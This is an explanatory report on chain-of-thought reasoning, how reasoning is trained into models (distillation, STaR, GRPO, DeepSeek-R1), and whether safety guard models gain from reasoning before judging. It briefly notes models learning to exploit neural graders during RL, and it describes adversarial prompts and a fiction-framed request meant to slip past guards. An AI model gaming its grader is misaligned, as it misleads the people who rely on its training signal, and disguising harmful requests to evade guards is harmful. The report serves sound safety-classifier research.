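# Chain-of-thought reasoning from prompting to training, and what it does for safety classification

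## Chain-of-thought prompting, safety classifiers and how they are scored

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a large language model writes out before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that prompting a model for such reasoning made it much better at arithmetic and logic puzzles. Developers have since moved from prompting for reasoning to training models to produce it, by having one model imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one (distillation) and by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer (reinforcement learning). They have also applied these methods to safety classifiers, which are models that judge whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is harmful. This report examines whether training on written reasoning improves those classifiers too.

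### Prompting for a chain of thought

Before 2022, people commonly prompted a language model with a few solved questions followed by a new one. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to each solved question and changed nothing else. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only its answer, but when the example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

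Eight hand-written examples of this kind more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than before. On problems that needed a single operation, the gain was tiny or negative.

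Wei and colleagues also tested why chain-of-thought prompting helped. They prompted models to write only an equation before the answer, only a row of dots as long as that equation, or the full reasoning after the answer. None of these helped much on GSM8K. The result for dots suggests that extra tokens alone were not enough for these models, and the result for reasoning after the answer suggests that the answer depended on the text before it.

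*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that chain-of-thought prompting can work without worked examples. The method adds "Let's think step by step" after the question, then gives the model the question and its own reasoning with a short cue for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, though eight worked examples did better on GSM8K, at 48.7%. The instruction did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions, and on one such set accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also found that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly in mathematics and logic.

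A single chain can go wrong at any step, so Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question and took a majority vote over the final answers. The method relies on correct chains tending to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. It raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote works only when the answer comes from a fixed set. Safe-or-unsafe verdicts meet that condition, but sampling 40 chains per message would make chatbot moderation expensive.

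### Why intermediate text can help

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layer below has computed. A longer prompt adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. The model can carry out more steps in sequence only by producing a token (a word or piece of a word), adding it to its input and running again. In the apple problem, after writing "3", the model can read it and add 6 on the next pass instead of doing both operations in one pass.

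*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quantifies how much serial computation a chain of thought adds. Without a chain, the model's depth limits how many computations it can do in sequence. Writing T tokens raises that limit to T, and a transformer of constant depth can then solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) lists tasks that a transformer can't do if it answers immediately, including checking whether a path joins two nodes of a graph and simulating a simple machine as it moves from state to state.

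These results concern what some transformer could do, whereas He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied what a given trained model can still do without its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach on it. They proved that a model whose chain is replaced with filler text cannot score above that ceiling, regardless of how it was trained. In their experiments, small transformers multiplied long sequences of group elements perfectly with a chain, and erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to chance. On two mathematics benchmarks, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

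A classifier needs a chain to exceed the accuracy ceiling for a single pass, but if that ceiling is close to 100%, a single pass could in principle do as well. He and colleagues worked with group products, whose ceilings are known, and mathematics benchmarks, whose ceilings are not. They did not test judgments of harm. Even a high ceiling would guarantee only that some single-pass computation suffices, and training might fail to find it. The theory therefore explains why chains help with arithmetic but does not establish whether they help with moderation.

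### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that classifies a chatbot's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, so that the operator can block unsafe ones. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is an early example, and many later guard models adopted its format. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Meta's red team, staff who specialise in probing models for harmful behaviour, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers used three quarters of these for training.

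The input to Llama Guard has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. Prompts and responses need separate verdicts because a safe question can get an unsafe reply. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under the criminal planning category.

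An operator can replace the harm categories because they are part of the input. Most tests still use a fixed taxonomy, meaning the same list of categories in training and in use. A run-time policy is a set of safety rules that the operator supplies in the input and that may differ from any the guard was trained on.

Llama Guard is a label-only guard. It was trained only on safety labels and gives its verdict directly. A reasoning guard is trained on reasoning traces, which are written-out pieces of reasoning, and writes its own reasoning before the verdict. The best-known example is GuardReasoner (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025). For each exchange, it writes a few numbered steps and then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. A label-only guard estimates P(y | x), the probability of verdict y given input x. A reasoning guard first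 samples a trace r from P(r | x) and then draws its verdict from P(y | x, r).

Writing out reasoning slows a guard down. Liu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter reasoning guard with one of the same size that they had trained on labels only. The reasoning guard produced about 260 tokens per query and took 36 milliseconds, while the label-only guard produced 17 tokens and took 14 milliseconds. Some later designs try to use reasoning selectively. *AdaGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a guard with a mode in which it writes out reasoning for only some items.

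*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) collects harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One asks how to kill a Python process, and it is paired with a request about killing a person. If a label-only guard's training has tied "kill" too closely to violence, the guard will label the Python question "unsafe" without showing why. In an invented example, a reasoning guard might write that a Python process is a running computer program, that killing it means stopping it, and that the request endangers no one, and then return "unharmful". The guard can use these written steps in its later computation, and a human reviewer can check them.

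A model can write down the decisive fact and still reach the wrong verdict. Röttger and colleagues tested chatbots rather than guard models. With its original instructions, Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38% of their harmless prompts. When a prompt asked about killing in a video game, the model usually noted in its reply that the question was about a game, but still refused.

The order of the output also matters. A reason-first guard writes its reasoning before its verdict, while a verdict-first guard gives the label and then an explanation, so software can act on the first word and leave the rest for an audit. That explanation comes too late to change the verdict, just as reasoning placed after the answer did not improve accuracy on arithmetic problems in Wei and colleagues' experiments. *RealGuard* (2026) separates these classification-first guards from guards that only classify and from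 guards with latent reasoning, which use extra computation in the model's internal states instead of written text.

### How researchers score a guard

A guard can miss a harmful item or flag a harmless one, and the common measures weigh these errors differently. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the guard flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R for the harmful class:

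F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's moderation tool on messages from real chatbot users. Its precision was 84.3% and its recall 11.7%, so most of the messages it flagged were toxic, but it missed nearly nine in ten toxic messages. Its F1 was 20.6%, whereas an ordinary average of the two figures would be 48%.

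Now suppose that a guard screens 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 harmless, and that the operator tries two settings.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged (of 1,000) | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless items flagged (of 9,000) | 900 | 90 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Precision | 47% | 82% |
| FPR | 10% | 1% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The two F1 scores are close, yet the stricter setting produces a tenth as many false alarms and catches half as much harmful content. Which setting is better depends on how serious each kind of error is, which F1 doesn't measure. Accuracy is a worse guide, because a guard that never flagged anything would score 90%, compared with 89% for the looser setting and 93% for the stricter one.

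Both columns can describe the same guard because its verdict is usually based on a score. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) obtained this score by supplying the opening of the guard's answer and comparing the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. For a guard that reasons, they did this after the reasoning. By default the guard flags an item when the probability of "Unsafe" passes 0.5, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise that threshold. Recall at 1% FPR, which is 40% in the example, is the share of harmful items the guard catches when the threshold lets it flag at most 1% of harmless ones.

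Chegini and colleagues argue that this is the figure that matters in practice. A classifier that flags 10% of harmless queries blocks many ordinary users, and services often need a false positive rate below 1%.

Unlike recall and FPR, F1 also depends on the share of harmful messages in the test set. If the guard in the table were tested on 1,000 harmful and only 1,000 harmless messages, the looser setting would flag 100 harmless ones and the stricter setting 10. F1 would then be 0.84 for the looser setting and 0.57 for the stricter, though the guard itself had not changed. A test set in which half the messages are harmful therefore favors a guard that flags freely, and the share in real traffic may be quite different.

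### The main test sets

Most studies of guard models use the same public datasets. The sizes given here are those Liu and colleagues used, except for ToxicChat and XSTest's own prompts.

- **ToxicChat** holds 10,166 messages that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023; 7.1% of them are toxic.
- **OpenAI Moderation** has 1,680 prompts with labels from OpenAI's own list of harm categories.
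- **WildGuardTest** has about 1,750 items each for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, including adversarial prompts meant to get around safeguards.
- **HarmBench** supplies 239 prompts and 602 responses, and some of the responses answer adversarial prompts.
- **BeaverTails** is the largest set of responses, with 3,021.
- **XSTest** consists of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe counterparts; guard studies mostly use chatbots' responses to them, 446 in the test for response harm.

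Averages over these sets depend on how a study weights them. Liu and colleagues weight each set by its size, so BeaverTails counts almost seven times as much as XSTest for response harm. They also trained on data from the training portions of WildGuard, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, among others, so a good part of the average measures performance on data similar to the training data.

The labels are open to dispute. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to recheck the items that GuardReasoner had got wrong, showing them its explanations. The corrections raised GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts from 81.1% to 89.9%, and the F1 of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model prompted to reason, from 78.0% to 81.3%. The procedure favours GuardReasoner because the annotators rechecked only its errors. Still, relabelling can move a score by three to nine points, so a one-point lead of one guard over another is weak evidence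 that its method is better.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about whether and when a safety classifier should reason. Liu and colleagues want the guard to reason before it judges, because they think the written steps make its verdicts more accurate, easier to check and better suited to new kinds of harm. Others would use written reasoning only in training. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested one such option in *Safety Through Reasoning*, training a guard on reasoning traces and then letting it answer directly. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) replaces the written steps with latent reasoning. Na (2026) argues in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that guards don't need to reason at all, because moderation is a bounded labelling task in which a small label-only guard matches much larger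 reasoning guards with about a hundredth of the computation.

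## How reasoning is trained into a model

Prompting for a chain of thought doesn't change the model, so every input has to include the instruction or worked examples. Wei and colleagues also found that small models did worse when they reasoned this way. Training a model on answers alone could work better than prompting it to reason. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered 36.6% of questions correctly with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after training on the answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported both figures and then improved on them by training the model on written reasoning as well.

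### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. The teacher writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. A program compares the answer with the known one, and if they differ, the teacher tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Only traces that end in the right answer enter the training set. Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 such traces from each of two teachers, on mathematics, science, medicine and commonsense questions.

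The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts it to reproduce given text token by token. For a question x, a trace r and an answer y, SFT maximises the average over the training set of

log p(r, y | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r)

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives this objective for traces filtered by their answers. log p(r | x) rises as the student becomes more likely to write the teacher's reasoning, and log p(y | x, r) rises as it becomes more likely to give the right answer after that reasoning. Training on labels alone would maximise log p(y | x), which doesn't include the reasoning r. A distilled student normally also writes out its reasoning when it is used, although Sreedhar and colleagues, among others, let theirs answer directly.

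Both terms are sums over tokens, and every token has the same weight. A trace may contain thousands of tokens while the final answer has fewer than ten, so nearly all the training signal concerns the wording of the reasoning.

The filter checks only the answer, so a trace with faulty reasoning passes if its answer happens to be right. This is rare when the answer is a large number and common when there are few options.

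### Self-training on correct traces

Zelikman and colleagues did without a stronger teacher. Their method, STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), trains a model on its own successes:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes a trace and an answer for every training question.
2. A filter keeps the traces that reach the right answer.
3. SFT on these traces produces a new model. It starts from the original weights each time, to avoid overfitting.
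4. The new model attempts the questions again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

This raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 68.8%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model scored 10.1%, compared with 5.8% after training on answers alone, even though it had produced usable traces for only a quarter of the training questions.

The loop stalls on questions that the model never gets right, because they contribute no traces. For these, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer and had it generate reasoning that led there, a step they call rationalization. In one of their example prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The reasoning that follows is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense.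 The researchers then left the hint out of the training data, as though the model had found the answer unaided. With these traces added, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger that had trained on answers alone.

Such a trace may justify an answer without showing how to find it. Without the hint, the model samples its reasoning from p(r | x) and has to select an option through that reasoning, whereas with the hint it samples from p(r | x, y) and can produce any text compatible with y. The reasoning about grapes doesn't explain why "fruit basket" is wrong, and someone who thought that was the answer could defend it just as fluently. A model trained on many such traces may learn to write a fluent defence of whichever option it has chosen.

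Zelikman and colleagues found that some traces with correct answers contained only a claim that the answer must have a certain property, an assertion that the chosen option had it, and the conclusion that the option was right. How often bad reasoning passes the filter depends on the task. In column addition, a wrong step nearly always produces a wrong total, so the filter removes most bad traces. A single round of training with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. On GSM8K, traces generated with hints made up only 0.5% of the training data, and accuracy reached 10.7%, hardly more than without hints.

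Safety labels are more like the grapes example than column addition. Once a model has been told that a prompt is unsafe, it can write that the prompt might facilitate harm, and it can do this for almost any prompt. Even without hints, the filter is weak when there are only two labels, because half of all blind guesses pass it. Zelikman and colleagues warned that yes-or-no decisions would yield many poor traces for this reason, and they left open how to filter them. In their experiments, sampling more widely to find correct answers produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

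### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

STaR discards wrong attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) can learn from them as well, by making the model less likely to repeat them. The dominant method for reasoning, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of attempts at the same question and gives each a reward, commonly 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then computes an advantage for each attempt i:

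A_i = (reward of attempt i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose that three of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

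| Right attempts | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success in a group and strongly discourages a lone failure. When all eight attempts earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the rewards for that question don't change the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most on the questions from which the model has most to learn. If a model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain no success.

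An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation. Both methods limit how far one update can move the model, and GRPO often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding only the answer improves the reasoning on average, provided that the groups of sampled responses are large and contain both successes and failures, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The effect weakens as the gap between those two success rates narrows. Suppose half of a model's reasoning traces are sound, and sound traces reach the right answer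 95% of the time. If unsound traces reach it 5% of the time, as they might when the answer is a number, their formula gives a sound trace an average advantage of 0.90. The advantage falls to 0.42 if unsound traces reach the right answer 60% of the time, as they might when there are only two possible verdicts.

GRPO can use any reward, including a score from another model, but researchers developed this kind of reasoning training mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. A program can check a safety verdict against a human label just as easily, and some researchers have trained guard models with that reward. However, annotators often disagree about which label is correct.

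### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model of this kind, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with similar scores in mathematics, along with its weights and an account of its training. Many research groups then set out to reproduce the method. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with a base model of 671 billion parameters, which had learned only to predict text. They applied GRPO to it without any SFT on worked solutions and called the result R1-Zero.

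The prompt asked the model to reason and then answer, inside separate tags. Simple rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training runs. Training took 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question.

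Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The reasoning traces grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches, though no one had shown it how.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the released model, R1, was trained in several more stages. Guo and colleagues collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct traces, had people and another model rewrite them in a readable style, and used them for SFT on the base model. The resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME. A round of RL raised this to 74.0%, and further SFT and RL raised it to 79.8% in the final model.

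DeepSeek also built a distillation set of about 800,000 samples. Around 600,000 were reasoning traces from a partly trained version of R1, filtered for correct answers and readability. The mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens. SFT on this set, without RL, turned ordinary open models into strong reasoners. A student model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

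To find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, Guo and colleagues ran RL for more than 10,000 steps on a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared it with a student of the same size distilled from R1:

| Benchmark | RL on the 32B model (%) | Distillation from R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
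| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better on all four benchmarks, by more than 25 points on AIME. This is good evidence for distilling when a developer has access to a strong teacher. It is weaker evidence about the two training methods themselves, because the student learned from a model about 20 times its size that had itself been trained with RL. Guo and colleagues did not run RL on the distilled students, though they expected that doing so would improve the students substantially.

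The results of direct RL also depended heavily on the starting model. In early trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, it brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. It worked better on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Guo and colleagues chose the mathematics model because it predated o1, so its earlier training could not have included long reasoning traces from o1.

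By contrast, the training text for R1's own base model included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek-R1 paper argues that training on this text let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If RL only selects among solutions that the base model can already produce, it makes the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

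pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k shows whether the model can reach the answer at all. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve question A 30% of the time and question B 2%, then after RL solve A 90% of the time and B never. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RL did better at k = 1, but their base models did better once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%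 while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could also solve almost every AIME question that the RL model could, and it assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL can reach. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, by Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), traces the loss to the hardest questions. The researchers sampled 256 answers per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after RL. The model's success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training questions it had originally got right 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.6 points on those it had got right one to four times. Of the test questions it had originally got right one to four times, 17% became unsolvable after training. Kim and colleagues attribute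 this to groups of attempts at a hard question that all fail. The question then contributes nothing to the update, which depends on easier questions instead, and the model can become even less likely to solve it.

Kim and colleagues' other experiment complicates the idea that RL only selects among solutions the base model can already produce. If it did, SFT on the base model's correct answers should improve accuracy about as much as RL does. That SFT raised accuracy on new questions only from 62.6% to 63.4%, whereas SFT on the RL model's correct answers raised it to 74.2%, close to the RL model's 74.8%. The RL model's solutions were evidently better to learn from, though they weren't noticeably longer. Kim and colleagues infer that the base model could not have produced these solutions, but the experiment doesn't establish this, since the base model might have produced them very rarely.

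Wen and colleagues object to pass@k itself, because it counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning is bad, and a base model that gets hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may find the right number that way. They used another model to judge the traces and required both the trace and the answer to be correct. On that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. But lucky answers can't fully explain why the curves cross under pass@k. Yue and colleagues had checked traces by hand for the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, and 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

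Other researchers think the training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project, reported that a model trained with prolonged RL could solve some problems that the base model had failed even when sampled many times. Long runs are hard to keep stable. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run caused a sharp drop in programming scores, and the researchers had to reset the reference model and the optimiser before training could continue.

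The clearest case of RL going beyond its base model comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small transformer rules for shortening strings of letters. Two of these rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time uses too many tokens, so the model needs shortcuts such as turning "bae" straight into "a". None of these shortcuts appeared in its earlier training.

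Before RL, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts each, and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. A method like STaR without hints improved faster at first but then levelled off. It trained the model to copy every step of a successful trace, including invalid steps that hadn't prevented a correct answer. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it suppresses steps that appear mostly in failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits.

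In both tasks, the new ability was combining familiar steps into shorter ones, and the training mixture for the letter task included enough easy problems for the model to earn some reward from the start. Cai and colleagues added a teacher to make up for the lack of such rewards on hard problems. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained it briefly on the teacher's traces for them, and then ran GRPO. This small amount of outside help extended what the models could solve, which ordinary RL again failed to do. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models with this method, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

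These experiments suggest that RL mainly makes existing ability more reliable, and that it can build new ability when easier problems provide a path to harder ones. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show what much larger runs achieve. The dispute matters less for a safety classifier than for mathematics. With only two verdicts to choose from, a handful of samples will usually include the right one, so a high pass@k means little. An operator needs the right verdict on the first attempt, and both sides agree that RL improves first-attempt accuracy in mathematics.

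### What distilled students inherit

A teacher's traces contain both facts and ways of reasoning. Kim and colleagues tried to separate them by distilling a student only on questions that its base model could already answer in some attempts. The student's accuracy rose, but it couldn't solve a wider range of questions, and it got worse on the hardest ones, much as models do under RL. The range did grow for DeepSeek's publicly released student. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends ability only when it brings new knowledge. Their comparison doesn't rule out that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples helped through their number and variety instead.

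Students may also copy how the teacher's reasoning looks more faithfully than how the teacher uses it. R1 tends to write more on problems that take people longer. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgments. The correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.64 for R1 but 0.34 for six students distilled from it. Ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes, prompted to think step by step, reached 0.53. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but their longer traces were not on the same problems.

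Hu and colleagues estimate that distillation multiplied the tokens used relative to accuracy by about 2.44, regardless of problem difficulty. The estimate uses averages for whole models, so it is weak evidence that the multiplier is the same for easy and hard problems. The distilled students were also more accurate than the ordinary models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7% overall and 96.4% against 83.9% on syllogisms. Hu and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to SFT weighting all tokens equally, which gives the student no way to tell a decisive step from filler.

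Griot and colleagues had other models condense the teachers' traces to between 9% and 21% of their original length, then trained students on the condensed versions. The students' own reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter, but full traces gave the highest accuracy in every comparison. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6% with full traces and 83.4% or 81.7% with condensed ones, depending on which model did the condensing. Truncating the original traces to the same length usually did no better than condensing them, and was often clearly worse for the smaller students. Some of the length is therefore useful, even if much of a trace is filler. An operator who pays for every token might still accept a loss of three to five points for much shorter output.

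Students trained only on the final answers did worst. The best of them scored 78.1%, compared with 86.2% for the same student when trained on full traces. Several others failed completely, and two kept writing until they hit the length limit on 99.9% of questions, so their scores reflect a failure to stop as well as to reason. Every student also made a single pass through its data, so those trained on answers alone were trained with far less computation than those trained on full traces.

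## The case for guard models that reason before they judge

One argument for reasoning first is that some messages disguise their intent. For example, a user might ask for a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches an apprentice, step by step, to extract a poison from a garden plant. The story is harmless, but the instructions would also work outside it, so a guard has to consider what an answer would contain. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *ThinkGuard* that guards which go straight to a label often fail to do this, so they let disguised requests through and block harmless ones that touch on a sensitive subject.

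A guard model trained only on labels may also learn shortcuts. It could fit the label for the poison request by treating any mention of poison as harmful, much as a guard may associate "kill" with violence. A reasoning trace can include the reason for the label, which is that the request seeks working instructions, so the model can learn the relevant distinction.

Liu and colleagues, who built GuardReasoner, add two arguments. First, many guards sort harm into preset categories, and a new kind of harm may fit none of them. A guard that reasons can describe the harm without choosing from a list, which should help it generalise. Second, a written reason helps with auditing because a moderator can check it against the message instead of having to guess why the guard answered "unsafe".

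A chatbot's reasoning can also be harmful, even when its final answer looks safe. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions to compare how well guards judge answers and reasoning traces. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 73.5% on answers but 61.8% on traces. Li and colleagues then trained small guards to write an analysis of a trace before rating it, and these guards had an average F1 of over 92% on the researchers' own tests of such traces. However, the new guards had learned from reasoning traces and the older ones from questions and answers, so the new guards' lead may owe as much to their training data as to the written analysis.

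### How GuardReasoner is trained

Liu and colleagues started with 127,544 labelled items from four public training sets, about two thirds of them from WildGuard. They gave GPT-4o each item's prompt, response and correct labels, and asked it to write the reasoning in small steps consistent with the conclusion. This produced 460,659 steps, or about 3.6 per item. Because GPT-4o had the labels, its reasoning traces are rationalizations like those in STaR.

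The first training stage used SFT to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on these traces and labels. For the second stage, the researchers sampled several outputs for each training item and kept the hard items, those with both right and wrong verdicts. To find more, they trained three further models on different parts of the data and added the hard items these models produced. This yielded between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs of outputs, depending on model size.

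The guard then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on two outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, and compares both with a frozen copy of the model to limit how far the model drifts. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −α log σ(A − B)

A = β log [P(right output) / P_ref(right output)]

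B = β log [P(wrong output) / P_ref(wrong output)]

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P_ref is the probability under the frozen copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as A rises above B. The constant β, here 0.01, controls how strongly the frozen copy restrains the model. The weight α ranges from 0.8 for items the model usually got right to 1.2 for items it usually got wrong.

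Like GRPO, this stage trains on failures as well as successes, but it uses pairs of outputs collected beforehand. (RSafe, another reasoning guard, uses reinforcement learning instead.) An output counts as right if its verdict is correct, regardless of its reasoning, so a poor argument for the correct label can become the preferred output.

### GuardReasoner against other guards

Liu and colleagues tested GuardReasoner on 13 benchmarks: six for harmful prompts, five for harmful responses and two for whether the chatbot refused. The table gives F1 in percent. The overall average weights the three tasks equally.

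| Model | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.5 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 69.4 | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o prompted to reason | 78.0 | 74.5 | 83.4 | 78.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.0 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 82.0 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 84.1 |

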